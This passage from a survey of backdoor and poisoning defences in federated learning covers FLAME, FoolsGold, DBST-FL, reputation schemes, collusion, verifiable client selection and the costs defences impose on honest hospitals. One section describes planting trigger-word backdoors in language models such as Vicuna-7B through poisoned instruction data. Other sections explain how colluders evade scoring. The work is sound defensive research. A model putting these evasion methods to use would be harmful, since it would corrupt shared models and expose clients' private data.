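FLAME caught almost every attacker in this test but missed most attackers in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues. Attackers here trained for five passes over their data and honest clients for two, which may have made the malicious updates easier to recognise. All 20 clients also took part in every round. *FedSurrogate* was tested under the same favourable conditions, and it might also do worse in an independent test.

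*FedSurrogate* kept attack success below 2.6% against three attacks designed to concentrate on particular layers or imitate honest updates. As the share of malicious clients grew, attack success stayed below 1.6% up to a 35% share, but rose to 15% at 40% and 75% at 45%. At 45%, or nine attackers among 20 clients, honest clients are still the majority, but the trusted cluster needs at least 11 members, so it must contain every honest client or admit an attacker. Uneven data make it hard for all 11 honest clients to fall into one cluster.

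The paper is also inconsistent about the second check. It describes a high score as a sign of an honest client, but its procedure readmits clients with low scores. Anyone building the system would need to consult the published code.

Both FLAME and *FedSurrogate* need to compare individual updates, so neither works with ordinary secure aggregation. Nguyen and colleagues also designed a version of FLAME that computes on hidden updates, with a similar aim to the encrypted scoring systems described earlier.

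### Looking for the trigger

A server that knew the trigger could add it to clean examples and measure how often each client's model gives the attacker's answer. *When Does Trust Help?* added such a check to RepGuard, using a trigger of magnitude 1. Attack success fell from 49% to 12%, with no loss of ordinary performance. A real server would not know the trigger, so the paper treats 12% as the best result such a check could achieve. It argues that earlier defences of this type reported attack success rates near zero because their designers had given them the trigger. Comparing defences therefore requires checking what information each one was given.

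A server that does not know the trigger can try to reconstruct it from the model. Neural Cleanse, an older method for image classifiers, searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer for almost any image. Finding such a pattern suggests a backdoor. Because the method can examine the combined model, the server can use it alongside secure aggregation and without identifying the attacker.

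Reconstruction works only if there is a pattern to find. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that Neural Cleanse works only for pixel patterns in classifiers with a limited number of classes. It would not find a backdoor that responds to green cars, or one that completes a certain sentence with a chosen brand name. Even searching for a known pattern may be too narrow. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) found in *SoK* that when several attackers each plant a piece of a trigger, one piece can work almost as well as the whole.

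These dependencies are typical of the field. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2023) concludes that most defences work only against well-known attacks and that an attacker who knows the defence can get around it. The results above broadly support this, though *FedSurrogate* withstood the adaptive attacks its designers tried. An attack-specific defence can protect a model well when its assumptions hold, but it does not work against every backdoor.

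### Honest clients with poisoned data

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies a backdoor that, unlike those discussed so far, involves no malicious client. In instruction tuning, developers train a language model on examples of questions and good answers. Clients may collect these examples from public websites or crowd workers, so someone outside the federation can insert poisoned ones. The clients then train honestly, without knowing that some of their data is poisoned.

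Zhao and colleagues trained two language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, to answer questions, using ten clients with IID data over 100 rounds. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a few meaningless letter pairs. When 10% of the training examples were poisoned and spread over all the clients, the attack success rate was between 93% and 99.5%. Poisoning 2% was enough for a success rate above 70%, and accuracy on clean questions fell only slightly.

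Averaging gives little protection here because the poisoned examples push all the affected clients' updates in a similar direction. If a share $\rho$ of clients each send an update with a component of length $s$ in the backdoor direction, the average has a component of length $\rho s$ in that direction. With one attacker among 100 clients, this is $0.01s$, which is why a lone attacker has to enlarge its update. If every client is affected, the component keeps its full length $s$.

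To measure this effect, Zhao and colleagues split the combined update $\Delta$ into a part $P$ along the backdoor direction and the remainder, and define a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert P \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - P \rVert^2}.$$

The ratio rises early in training, as the model learns the backdoor, then falls because the poisoned examples no longer cause large updates. A filter introduced late in training would therefore find less to detect, even though the model already contains the backdoor. A server could not use this ratio to detect an attack, because calculating it requires knowing which clients are affected. The researchers estimated the backdoor direction by subtracting the average update of the unaffected clients from that of the affected ones.

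The team then tested three defences while varying how many clients had poisoned data. Without a defence, attack success rose from under 1% with one affected client out of ten to over 60% with four. Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept attack success close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected. FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a rule such as the median, did not prevent the rise. All three defences failed once more than half of the clients were affected.

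When fewer than half of the updates were poisoned, Krum and FreqFed worked even though no client was malicious, because they depend on the updates, not on the clients' intentions. The IID data probably helped by making clean updates similar to one another. When more than half are poisoned, a defence that treats the majority as normal will favour the poisoned updates. The experiment shows this change clearly, but it used only ten clients and IID data, so it does not establish where the change would occur in a larger or more varied federation.

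This case is difficult for trust-based selection because the affected clients have stable identities, take part regularly and follow the protocol. Their conduct gives the server no reason to exclude them. A score based on clean data at the server might still detect poisoned updates, because it does not depend on most clients being clean, but Zhao and colleagues did not test one. If every client has some poisoned data, the server has no clean client to select, even with a perfect ranking. The remaining options are to remove poisoned examples before clients train on them, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, or to find and repair the backdoor in the combined model.

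## Collusion among clients and collusion with the server

Colluding clients deliberately push a model in the same direction, and they can coordinate their updates to suit the server's scoring method. Honest clients with poisoned data can also push a model in the same direction without knowing it.

### How colluders get past a score

Colluding clients can make their update look like the consensus. Suppose ten clients send updates of length 1. Seven are honest, but their data differ so much that their updates are at right angles to one another. The other three collude and send the same update, at right angles to the honest ones. The average of all ten has a cosine of 0.25 with each honest update and 0.75 with each colluding one. A server that weighted clients in proportion to this cosine would give the three colluders 56% of the weight. If the seven honest updates all pointed the same way,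 the colluders would get only 16%.

Colluders can also divide an attack into parts that look harmless. Averaging depends only on the sum of their updates, so two attackers who want to send $a_1$ and $a_2$ can send

$$a_1+\zeta \quad\text{and}\quad a_2-\zeta$$

instead, where $\zeta$ is random noise. The sum stays the same, but the two updates no longer resemble each other. Similarly, ten clients can each send a tenth of an update that a length limit would have caught. Lian and colleagues describe published attacks that preserve the sum while shrinking or rotating each update.

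A single attacker can do all this with Sybils. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a model on handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding images of a different digit. Adding one client with 1s labelled as 7s made the model classify 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Two such clients raised this to 96.2%, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. The attacker did not need to outnumber all ten honest clients, because only one of them held any 1s.

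*XFED* argues that poisoning collusion is unrealistic, citing earlier work that puts the share of clients needed for a successful attack at around 20%. The digit experiment shows that an attack on one class can need far fewer clients when few honest clients hold that class.

### FoolsGold and clients that resemble each other

Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold, the defence mentioned earlier that penalises unusually similar updates, to stop such attacks. In each round the server

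1. adds up each client's updates so far to get a history $H_i$;
2. computes the cosine $c_{ij}$ between every pair of histories, using the parameters that matter most to the model's output;
3. reduces $c_{ij}$ for client $i$ if client $j$ has an even closer match elsewhere, a step called pardoning;
4. gives each client a preliminary weight $\alpha_i = 1-\max_{j\neq i} c_{ij}$ and rescales these so that the largest is 1;
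5. pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, so that with the standard setting anything below about 0.38 becomes 0 and anything above about 0.62 becomes 1.

The server multiplies each update by its client's weight and adds the results to the model. Adding Sybils makes the attack easier to detect, because each Sybil's updates then closely match those of more clients. In one test, FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 Sybils when only ten clients were honest. Multi-Krum failed once Sybils made up more than a third of the clients.

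FoolsGold can also penalise honest clients whose updates resemble one another. Suppose two of ten hospitals treat similar patients, and their update histories have a cosine similarity of 0.8, while every other pair has a similarity of 0.2. The two hospitals get a preliminary weight of 0.2 and the others get 0.8. Rescaling changes these weights to 0.25 and 1, and the last step reduces the two hospitals' weight to zero. The pardoning step does not help them, because each is the other's closest match. If all ten hospitals were equally similar, rescaling would give every one of them full weight. The risk is therefore greatest for a small group of honest clients that resemble one another more than the rest do.

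Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on clients whose data ranged from entirely separate to completely mixed, and attack success stayed below 1% throughout. In a separate test on network traffic, however, FoolsGold penalised an honest client because it appeared to be colluding with a lone attacker. FoolsGold also performed worst against lone attackers, who have no partner to resemble, and Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with Multi-Krum for that case.

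FoolsGold was also tested against Sybils that knew how it worked. The cancelling noise described above defeated FoolsGold when the defence compared all parameters, but not when it compared only the most important 10%. In another attack, Sybils sent poisoned updates only when their histories were dissimilar enough. This could succeed, but the most cautious version required at least ten Sybils for each honest client with data from the targeted class.

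FoolsGold needs access to every client's updates, and Fung and colleagues assume that the system does not use secure aggregation. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) adds that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. With 10,000 clients, the server would have to compare about 50 million pairs.

### DBST-FL: two scores multiplied

*DBST-FL* (Alazab, Tom and colleagues, 2026), designed for networks of industrial devices, scores how each client's update looks and how the resulting model performs, then multiplies the two scores.

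The behavioural score $B_i$ is the average of three measures: the cosine between the client's update and a trimmed mean of updates from a random group of clients, a running average of its agreement with the other clients, and its distance from the average update. The functional score $S_i$, which the paper calls semantic trust, is the average of two tests on the server's own data. One measures accuracy on clean examples. The other uses 500 artificially distorted examples and lowers the score if the client's model does suspiciously better on them than the current shared model. The client's weight is

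$$A_i = \frac{B_iS_i}{\sum_j B_jS_j},$$

and the server excludes clients with $B_i$ below 0.6.

Multiplying the two scores prevents a high one from making up for a low one. A client with $B_i=0.9$ and $S_i=0.2$ gets 0.18, compared with 0.55 if the server averaged them. But the functional score $S_i$ is itself an average, so a backdoored model that is 95% accurate on clean examples has an $S_i$ of at least 0.475, even if it fails the other test completely. The functional score can therefore roughly halve such a client's weight, but cannot reduce it to zero.

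The experiments used 30 clients, nine of them malicious, with uneven data ($\alpha=0.5$). The table gives average accuracy (%) over six attacks, four untargeted or label-based and two backdoors.

| Method | Edge-IIoTset (industrial sensors) | UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) |
|---|---|---|
| DBST-FL | 94.75 | 97.99 |
| Trimmed mean | 92.12 | 98.63 |
| Median | 91.83 | 98.52 |
| Plain averaging | 92.07 | 97.39 |

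DBST-FL was the most accurate on the first dataset, but the median and the trimmed mean beat it on the second. Plain averaging did nearly as well as the robust rules, so most of these attacks cannot have been very damaging. Plain averaging kept 92% of its normal accuracy in its worst case on the network traffic, compared with 88% for DBST-FL.

The backdoor results are stronger. On the sensor data, attack success was 2% for a backdoor triggered by fixed values in certain columns and 6% for one triggered by a region of ordinary-looking inputs. The corresponding rates were 70% and 85% under plain averaging, and 30% and 38% under Multi-Krum. The comparison did not include the median or the trimmed mean. Alazab and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attackers tailored their updates to the scoring formulas.

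Collusion reversed the effect of the trust scores. The nine attackers made up 30% of the clients, so they would have had roughly 30% of the total weight if the server had treated all clients equally. In a separate test with a backdoor and no collusion, they received 13.9%. They received 48.6% when they coordinated a poisoning attack in every round, and 45.7% when they alternated between attacking and behaving honestly. Each colluder had about twice the weight of an honest client, so the scores were worse than having none.

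The distance measure shows how this can happen. It compares a client's squared distance from the average update with the mean squared distance of all clients, $\sigma^2$:

$$D_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \Delta_i-\bar\Delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

If one client moves far away from 29 identical ones, its $D_i$ is practically zero. If nine of the 30 move away together, they pull the average towards themselves and increase $\sigma^2$. Each of the nine then has a $D_i$ of 0.31, however far they move, while the honest clients' scores drop to 0.81.

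Accuracy stayed high in both collusion tests, at 94.4% and 98.0%. In the alternating test, the clients attacking at any one time had only 22.6% of the weight, which may explain its higher accuracy. High accuracy suggests that the attackers' updates did little harm to ordinary performance, but no attack success rate is reported for either test, so it is unclear what a coalition with almost half of the weight could do with a backdoor.

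### Spending earned trust

A client can also earn trust before it attacks. Suppose that after each round the server calculates a client's new reputation as 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the client's score for that round, and excludes clients whose reputation is below 0.6. A client with a perfect reputation begins to attack, and the server detects every attack and gives the client a score of 0 for that round.

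| Attack | Reputation before | Takes part? | Reputation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | yes | 0.90 |
| 2nd | 0.90 | yes | 0.81 |
| 3rd | 0.81 | yes | 0.73 |
| 4th | 0.73 | yes | 0.66 |
| 5th | 0.66 | yes | 0.59 |
| 6th | 0.59 | no | |

The client takes part in five attack rounds before the server excludes it. Ten colluders could keep one attacker active for 50 rounds by taking turns and behaving honestly while they waited. If a client attacked only in every third round and scored 1 in the others, its reputation would never fall below 0.63, so it could continue indefinitely.

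A shorter memory would help, but it would also make the server more likely to exclude honest clients. If the old reputation counted for only half, one score of 0 would exclude an attacker, but also an honest client whose data happened to be unusual in that round. Shortening the memory cannot prevent the first attack, and one attack is enough for model replacement.

The example favours the server because it assumes that every attack gets a score of 0. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, honest clients ended with an average reputation about 0.61 higher than that of malicious clients when FLAME did the filtering. But the paper assumes that a malicious client's reputation falls steadily, so it does not model clients who behave well before attacking.

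Colluders can also raise one another's reputations. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns of this when clients grade their peers, and *PoCQ* (2026), a defence for training without a central server, notes that colluding validators can vote down honest clients' updates. If three randomly chosen clients vote on each update, as in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, and 30% of all clients collude, colluders have a majority in about 22% of votes. If the honest voters are always right, an honest client's update passes about 78% of the time and an attacker's about 22%, so the scores still separate the two groups, but less clearly than they would without collusion.

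### Designs that expect betrayal

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *When Zero-Trust Meets Federated Learning*, assume that any trusted client may turn malicious. The server records whether each client's performance was unsatisfactory, neutral or satisfactory, and multiplies old records by 0.9 each time it adds a new one. It turns these records into a trust value $V_k$ and admits clients above a threshold. It then chooses the weights $p_k$ so as to minimise the damage that the worst possible single betrayal could do, while keeping the weighted average of trust above a minimum $\theta$:

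$$\min_p\ \max_k\ \mathrm{loss}(p_k) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_k p_kV_k \ge \theta,\quad \sum_k p_k = 1.$$

Suppose three clients have trust values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 and could all do the same harm at a given weight. If $\theta$ is 0.75, the best choice is to give each a third of the weight. If $\theta$ is 0.8, the first client must have half. Raising the trust requirement $\theta$ therefore increases the loss if the most trusted client becomes malicious.

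The team tested the method on handwritten digits with 50 clients, one of which began to add subtle noise to its model. The error was lower than without the defence, though higher than without a betrayal. Both the test and the formula cover only one betrayer at a time. If ten of 50 equally weighted clients colluded, they would still have 20% of the weight. The optimisation also makes sense only if the amount of noise does not depend on the weight. However, one of the paper's formulas makes the betrayer's noise inversely proportional to its weight, in which case changing the weights would make no difference.

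FLARE, the reputation system by Younesi and colleagues, adjusts its cut-off to the intensity of recent attacks. This could shorten a series of betrayals, but the cut-off can tighten only after the server has noticed the first ones. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* treats each client's trustworthiness as a hidden state, which the server re-estimates every round from the partial evidence that secure aggregation lets it see. Such an estimate reacts quickly to betrayal only if the underlying model allows for honest clients turning malicious.

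### More attackers or a divided trigger

In a distributed backdoor attack, several clients each plant one piece of a trigger. Earlier studies reported that this works better than one client planting the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies in November 2026 and found that none had compared a divided trigger with a whole one planted by the same number of attackers. The apparent benefit of dividing the trigger could therefore have come from having more attackers.

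To separate the two effects, they compared one attacker using the whole trigger, four attackers using the whole trigger, and four attackers each using one piece. Most of the 875 training runs had 100 clients, from which the server picked ten at random each round. The attackers took part for 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds with only honest clients.

Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every configuration, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The largest increases came from tests with 14 attackers. Dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the divided and undivided versions of the attack were equally well tuned. In one setting, a single attacker who attacked four times had a success rate within 6.1 points of that of four attackers.

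The effect of dividing the trigger depended on where the pieces were. On CIFAR-10, placing them close together in one corner of the image reduced attack success by 9.6 points after the honest rounds, while placing them in all four corners increased it by 16.6 points. The wider layout also made the backdoor harder to remove, since it still worked 58.4% of the time after a repair with Neural Cleanse, compared with 35.4% for the undivided one.

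Dividing the trigger did not help the attackers get past the server's filters. The next table gives results in per cent for CIFAR-10, with four attackers and the pieces of the trigger close together.

| Defence | Attack success, whole trigger | Attack success, divided trigger | Malicious updates admitted, whole / divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4 | 3.0 | 5 / 4 |
| FLAME | 27.7 | 8.8 | 22 / 17 |
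| FLTrust | 20.6 | 6.6 | 64 / 58 |
| Clipping and noise | 71.5 | 60.7 | 100 / 100 |

These results support screening clients before training, because a screen that reduces four attackers to one removes most of the distributed attack's strength. They also show how few colluders a backdoor needs. Four attackers with the whole trigger, only 4% of the clients, reached at least 80% success in 57 of 60 undefended models. The experiments covered patches on images, and the colluders did not coordinate to disguise their individual updates while preserving the sum.

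### Filling a round with colluders

In privacy collusion, the server subtracts the colluders' updates from the sum to expose the one that remains, which takes 99 colluders in a round of 100 clients. A malicious server needs fewer if it also lies about which clients dropped out. With the threshold of 67 used earlier for the masking protocol, 34 of the 100 clients colluding is enough to unmask an individual upload.

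The server can create such a round deliberately. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* describes a server that follows the training procedure correctly but picks one victim and fills the other places with colluders, which can be Sybils it created itself. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lotto* that even if 99% of 100,000 clients are honest, the other 1,000 are more than enough to fill a round of a few hundred.

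The server can also attack without colluders. It runs one round with the victim and a group of other clients, then another with only the group, sending the same model both times. The group's updates should be similar in both rounds, so the difference between the two sums approximates the victim's update. If the first sum is 21 and the group's total is 12 in both rounds, the victim's value is 9. If the group's total rises to 12.2 in the second round, the server's estimate is 8.8.

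The blockchain paper tested this on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, six of them in each round. Using the estimated model, the server could identify whether a picture was in the victim's training data with 74.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For one class of pictures, its accuracy was 92%.

Noise gives less protection when the server controls selection. In some systems, each client adds a share of the noise that protects the sum, and colluders can leave theirs out. In a simulation by Jiang and colleagues, 40% of participants left out their noise over 50 rounds, and the privacy loss $\varepsilon$ reached 11.8 instead of the planned 6.

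### Verifiable random selection

Both papers respond by taking the choice of clients away from the server. They use a verifiable random function, which turns a client's secret key and a public input into a random-looking number, together with a proof that the client computed it correctly. In *Lotto*, a round works as follows:

1. The server announces the round number, the number of clients $n$ in the pool and the number of places $s$.
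2. Each client computes its random number from the round number and its key. It applies to take part if the number falls in the lowest $1.3\,s/n$ of the range. The factor of 1.3 makes it likely that enough clients apply.
3. The server picks $s$ of the applicants at random and sends them the list of participants with all the proofs.
4. The participants check the proofs, sign the list and leave the round if their lists differ.

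A dishonest server can still cheat in the third step by rejecting only honest applicants. On average, this raises the colluders' share by a factor of at most about 1.3, so if 1% of the pool colludes, a round should contain at most about 1.3% colluders.

Jiang and colleagues give an example in which 200 clients are selected from 200,000, of which 1,000 are colluders. If the server chooses freely, it can always make colluders more than 5% of those selected. With verifiable selection, the probability that colluders exceed 5% is at most about 1 in 8 million.

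Clients must not be able to choose keys that improve their chances of selection. In a simple scheme that selects clients using their public keys and the round number, colluders could wait until everyone else had registered and then try different keys until they found favourable ones. The blockchain design prevents this by using randomness from the blockchain in each round. In *Lotto*, a separate authority generates the keys.

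Neither design changes the share of colluders in the pool, which a server could increase by registering Sybils. Jiang and colleagues therefore rely on registration with a verifiable identity, such as a personal ID, to make many Sybils hard to register.

### What the power to select by trust allows

Trust-based selection gives the server back the power to choose participants, which verifiable random selection removes. Clients usually cannot check one another's trust scores, so a malicious server can give colluders high scores and honest clients low ones. If 1% of 10,000 clients collude and the server selects the 70 clients with the highest scores in each round, the 100 colluders can fill every place. Publishing the scoring formula would not fully solve the problem, because colluders could earn high scores by training well.

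Jiang and colleagues propose a compromise. The server may exclude a limited share $d$ of clients on the basis of their scores, and must then use verifiable random selection among the rest. If a share $p$ of all clients collude, the worst case is that the server excludes only honest ones. The colluders' share of the remaining pool is then

$$p' = \frac{p}{1-d}.$$

| Share of clients the server may exclude | Worst-case share of colluders, starting from 5% |
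|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% |

A server can use trust scores to remove the worst-behaved fifth of its clients with little loss of privacy, but this protection disappears if it picks only the best few from a large population. The participants enforce a minimum pool size by refusing to continue if too few clients remain. *Lotto* was designed for selecting clients by speed and data quality, but the same calculation applies to trust scores.

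The compromise does not help a consortium of ten hospitals that all take part in every round, because no participants are drawn at random. Excluding one hospital for a low trust score exposes its update, much as excluding a client after group testing does, because the sums before and after the exclusion differ by roughly that update. Adding noise to the sums or changing several participants at once would reduce the leak.

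*ClusterGuard* (Zhao, Wan and Guan) uses verifiable random functions to assign clients to groups, so that neither the server nor the clients can arrange who is grouped with whom. The server sees only group sums, which it filters by length and direction to detect poisoning. Random grouping makes exposure of a client's update less likely but does not rule it out. If 100 clients form groups of five and 20 of them collude with the server, the probability that an honest client's four partners all collude is about 0.13%. If the groups change every round, the probability that this happens to a given honest client at least once in 100 rounds is about 12%.

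### What "collusion-resistant" covers

*ClusterGuard* treats clients who steal updates and clients who poison the model as separate kinds of attacker, with different assumptions for each. Many cryptographic papers consider only privacy. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use "collusion resilience" in this privacy-only sense in *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation*. In their setting, clients send masked updates to relays, which pass them on to a server. A server colluding with up to $T$ clients must learn nothing about the other clients' updates beyond what follows from the total and the colluders' own updates.

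Li and colleagues prove that a protocol can resist $T$ colluding clients only if more than $T$ clients remain in the round. With two relays and at least five remaining clients at each, a protocol can resist up to nine colluders. But if exactly ten clients remain and nine collude, those nine can still recover the tenth client's update by subtracting their own from the total, and this does not violate the guarantee.

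The guarantee, like that of the masking protocol described earlier, also places no limit on what clients send. A protocol's resistance to collusion by up to $T$ clients therefore does not imply that the trained model resists such collusion.

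## What each approach costs honest clients and operators

Defences run in every round, so even when nobody attacks, they may ignore honest clients, add noise or take up time.

### One hospital with a rare disease

Five honest hospitals train a model with two parameters, one for common cases and one for a rare disease. Four hospitals see only common cases and send the update (1, 0). The fifth treats only the rare disease and sends (0, 1).

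| Method | Combined update |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Median | (1, 0) |
| FLTrust, root dataset without the rare disease | (1, 0) |
| FLTrust, root dataset with the hospitals' exact mix | (0.78, 0.05) |

The specialist has no effect on the median because four of the five values for the second parameter are 0. It also has no effect under FLTrust if the server's own update is (1, 0), because the specialist's update is at right angles to the server's and scores 0. Even if the server's update is (0.8, 0.2), the specialist scores 0.24 while the others score 0.97, and its effect on the second parameter is a quarter of what it would be under plain averaging.

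A reputation system carries a low score into later rounds. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which clients with rare data lose influence and the model works less and less well for them. Scoring clients by loss has a similar problem. According to *FedPCA* (2025), clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have high losses, so a server that downgrades one group tends to downgrade the other.

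### Measured losses without an attacker

Malkani (2026) measured these costs in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, using three medical datasets naturally divided by hospital or region. The table gives the results as percentages when every client is honest but the server guards against one attacker. The breast cancer measure is the share of comparable patient pairs whose order of survival the model predicts correctly. The skin lesion measure is balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common classes equal weight.

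| Rule, all clients weighted equally | Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Breast cancer, 6 regions | Skin lesions, 6 centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Krum | needs 5 clients | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Multi-Krum | needs 5 clients | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

The effect on accuracy ranges from a small gain on the heart data to a loss of more than half under Krum on the skin data. Which hospitals lose influence also varies by dataset, because these rules penalise updates that are far from the others, whatever the hospital's size. In the heart data, the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, had about half of an equal share of influence under the median. In the skin data, the largest centre lost about half of its share, and Multi-Krum completely excluded another honest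 centre with 1,807 training images.

Weighting hospitals by their number of patients can make this worse. Under a weighted median, the 30-patient hospital had no influence. In the skin data, one centre held 53% of the images, so it alone determined the weighted median. Accuracy at another centre was then 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under weighted averaging. Malkani used only linear models, so these losses may be larger or smaller in deep networks.

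Excluding an honest hospital by mistake can make the model less accurate. In the same study, leaving out the largest heart hospital lowered accuracy by 8.2 points under plain averaging and 19.1 under the median. The loss can be even larger for the excluded hospital's own patients, with accuracy falling by up to 34 points for heart patients and up to 42 for skin lesions across all the aggregation rules.

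Such mistakes are common. FLAME wrongly flagged 32% of honest clients in the tests described earlier, and *FedSurrogate* flagged 5% to 8%. *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI* (Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues, 2026) presents OptiGradTrust, which combines six measures of each update, including its length, its agreement with a server reference and an approximate Shapley value. When four of ten clients sent noise, the system found all four, but only 67% of the clients it flagged were malicious, so it must have flagged about two of the six honest clients. Elsewhere the paper reports tests with no false positives, but one of them has a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 80%, which is possible only if a third of the flagged clients were honest.

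OptiGradTrust's Shapley score also depended more on how typical a client's data was than on whether the client was honest. An attacker whose data closely matched the test set received the highest score, 1.0, while honest clients scored between 0.017 and 0.118 in the final round.

### Designs that protect unusual clients

One remedy, called bucketing, averages clients in random groups before applying a robust rule such as the median. Suppose five of twelve hospitals treat a disease and send 1 for its parameter, while the other seven send 0. The median is 0. If the server first averages the hospitals in pairs, at least three of the six averages are above 0 regardless of the pairing, so the median is also above 0. If only one hospital treats the disease, five of the six averages are 0, so the median is 0 and that hospital still has no influence.

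Bucketing also lets each attacker contaminate a whole group. If twelve hospitals are grouped in pairs, the median can tolerate two attackers instead of five. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes this loss of tolerance and the extra computation.

Centred clipping, which had the lowest cost in most of Malkani's tests, keeps every client but limits its pull. The server starts from a reference $v$, such as the previous combined update, and moves it by

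$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\Delta_i - v)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

No client can move the result by more than $\tau/n$ in one step. In the example with five hospitals, a reference of (0.8, 0.2) and a limit $\tau$ of 0.5 give a result of (0.89, 0.11). If the hospitals kept sending the same updates, the second value would settle near 0.09, and the specialist would lose more than half of its influence but not all of it.

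Other designs change the score. *FedPCA* scores a client's loss relative to how well the model could be expected to perform on that client's data. *Fed-Equilibrium Framework for Topological Pareto Control* (2026) gives small clinics extra weight, but only after a cosine filter, so it cannot help a clinic that the filter has removed.

*FUSE* (2026) addresses systems that enlarge the updates of clients with high losses, which makes honest updates look like scaled attacks. It reconstructs each update as far as possible from updates computed on a small trusted dataset, and treats the remainder as suspicious. If an honest client has data on a disease missing from the trusted dataset, the part of its update that reflects that disease would probably be treated as suspicious.

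### Who supplies the root dataset

The operator can buy or collect a root dataset, use a public one, or ask clients to donate examples. Text written by paid volunteers differs from clients' private messages, and public scans may come from different machines than the clients use. Donated examples are data that federated learning was meant to leave with the clients.

A poor match between the root dataset and clients' data can reduce accuracy. FLTrust's accuracy under attack fell from 71.9% to 28.3% when clients' data became very uneven. Rare classes are the hardest to represent. If a disease affects 0.5% of patients, a random root dataset of 100 patients has a 61% chance of containing no cases. The operator would need about 600 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one.

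A server that holds a root dataset can still benefit from federated learning, because judging a model takes less data than training one. With 1,000 examples, the server can measure an accuracy of 90% to within about one percentage point (one standard error). But those examples would include only about five cases of the disease, so each case would change the measured detection rate by 20 percentage points. A dataset large enough to judge rare classes well may be large enough to train a useful model, so operators should compare the federated model with one trained on the root dataset alone.

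A root dataset defeats the purpose of federated learning where the law or the clients' agreement forbids any record from leaving its owner and no public substitute exists.

### The price of privacy noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about an individual record by adding random noise. An algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

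$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy and more noise. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that this kind of privacy and robustness together cost more accuracy than the sum of their separate costs. Their theorem has the following assumptions:

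- There are $n \ge 3$ clients with $m$ records each, and $f < n/2$ of the clients may be malicious.
- The server follows the protocol but studies every message, so each honest client's messages must be $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private.
- Clients do not communicate directly with one another.
- The model has $d$ parameters, and the loss is the squared distance between the parameters and a record, so training amounts to estimating an average.
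- The mean squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their average is at most $G^2$, with $G \ge 1$.
- Privacy is strong: $\varepsilon \le 1/\big(4\sqrt{2n\ln(m+1)}\big)$, and $2^{-m^{1-\gamma}} \le n\delta \le 1/(8m^{1+\gamma})$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the algorithm's expected loss on the honest clients' data is always within $\varrho$ of the lowest possible loss, where $\varrho \le (f+1)/(100(n-f))$. Then

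$$\varrho \;\gtrsim\; \frac{d}{n\,(m\varepsilon)^2} + \frac{f}{n\,(m\varepsilon)^2} + \frac{f\,G^2}{n},$$

where $\gtrsim$ means "at least of the order of", apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of privacy alone and the third is the cost of robustness alone. The second is the extra cost of combining them.

The second term is $f/d$ times the first, so with three attackers and a million parameters it is negligible. But reaching the bound requires a suitable aggregation rule. The known guarantee for the median has an extra factor of $d$ in the second term, making it $f$ times the first. Allouah and colleagues' rule matches the bound up to a logarithmic factor for smooth, strongly convex losses, but it has to examine every possible set of $n-f$ clients. There are 220 such sets for twelve clients and three attackers, and about 17 trillion for 100 clients and ten attackers.

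The privacy condition is also very strict. With twelve clients holding 1,000 records each, $\varepsilon$ must be at most 0.019, while the experiments described below use values of 1 or more. Allouah and colleagues note that a different proof would remove this restriction but give a looser bound.

The theorem does not apply to secure aggregation, which adds no noise to the total and conflicts with robust rules only because it hides individual updates.

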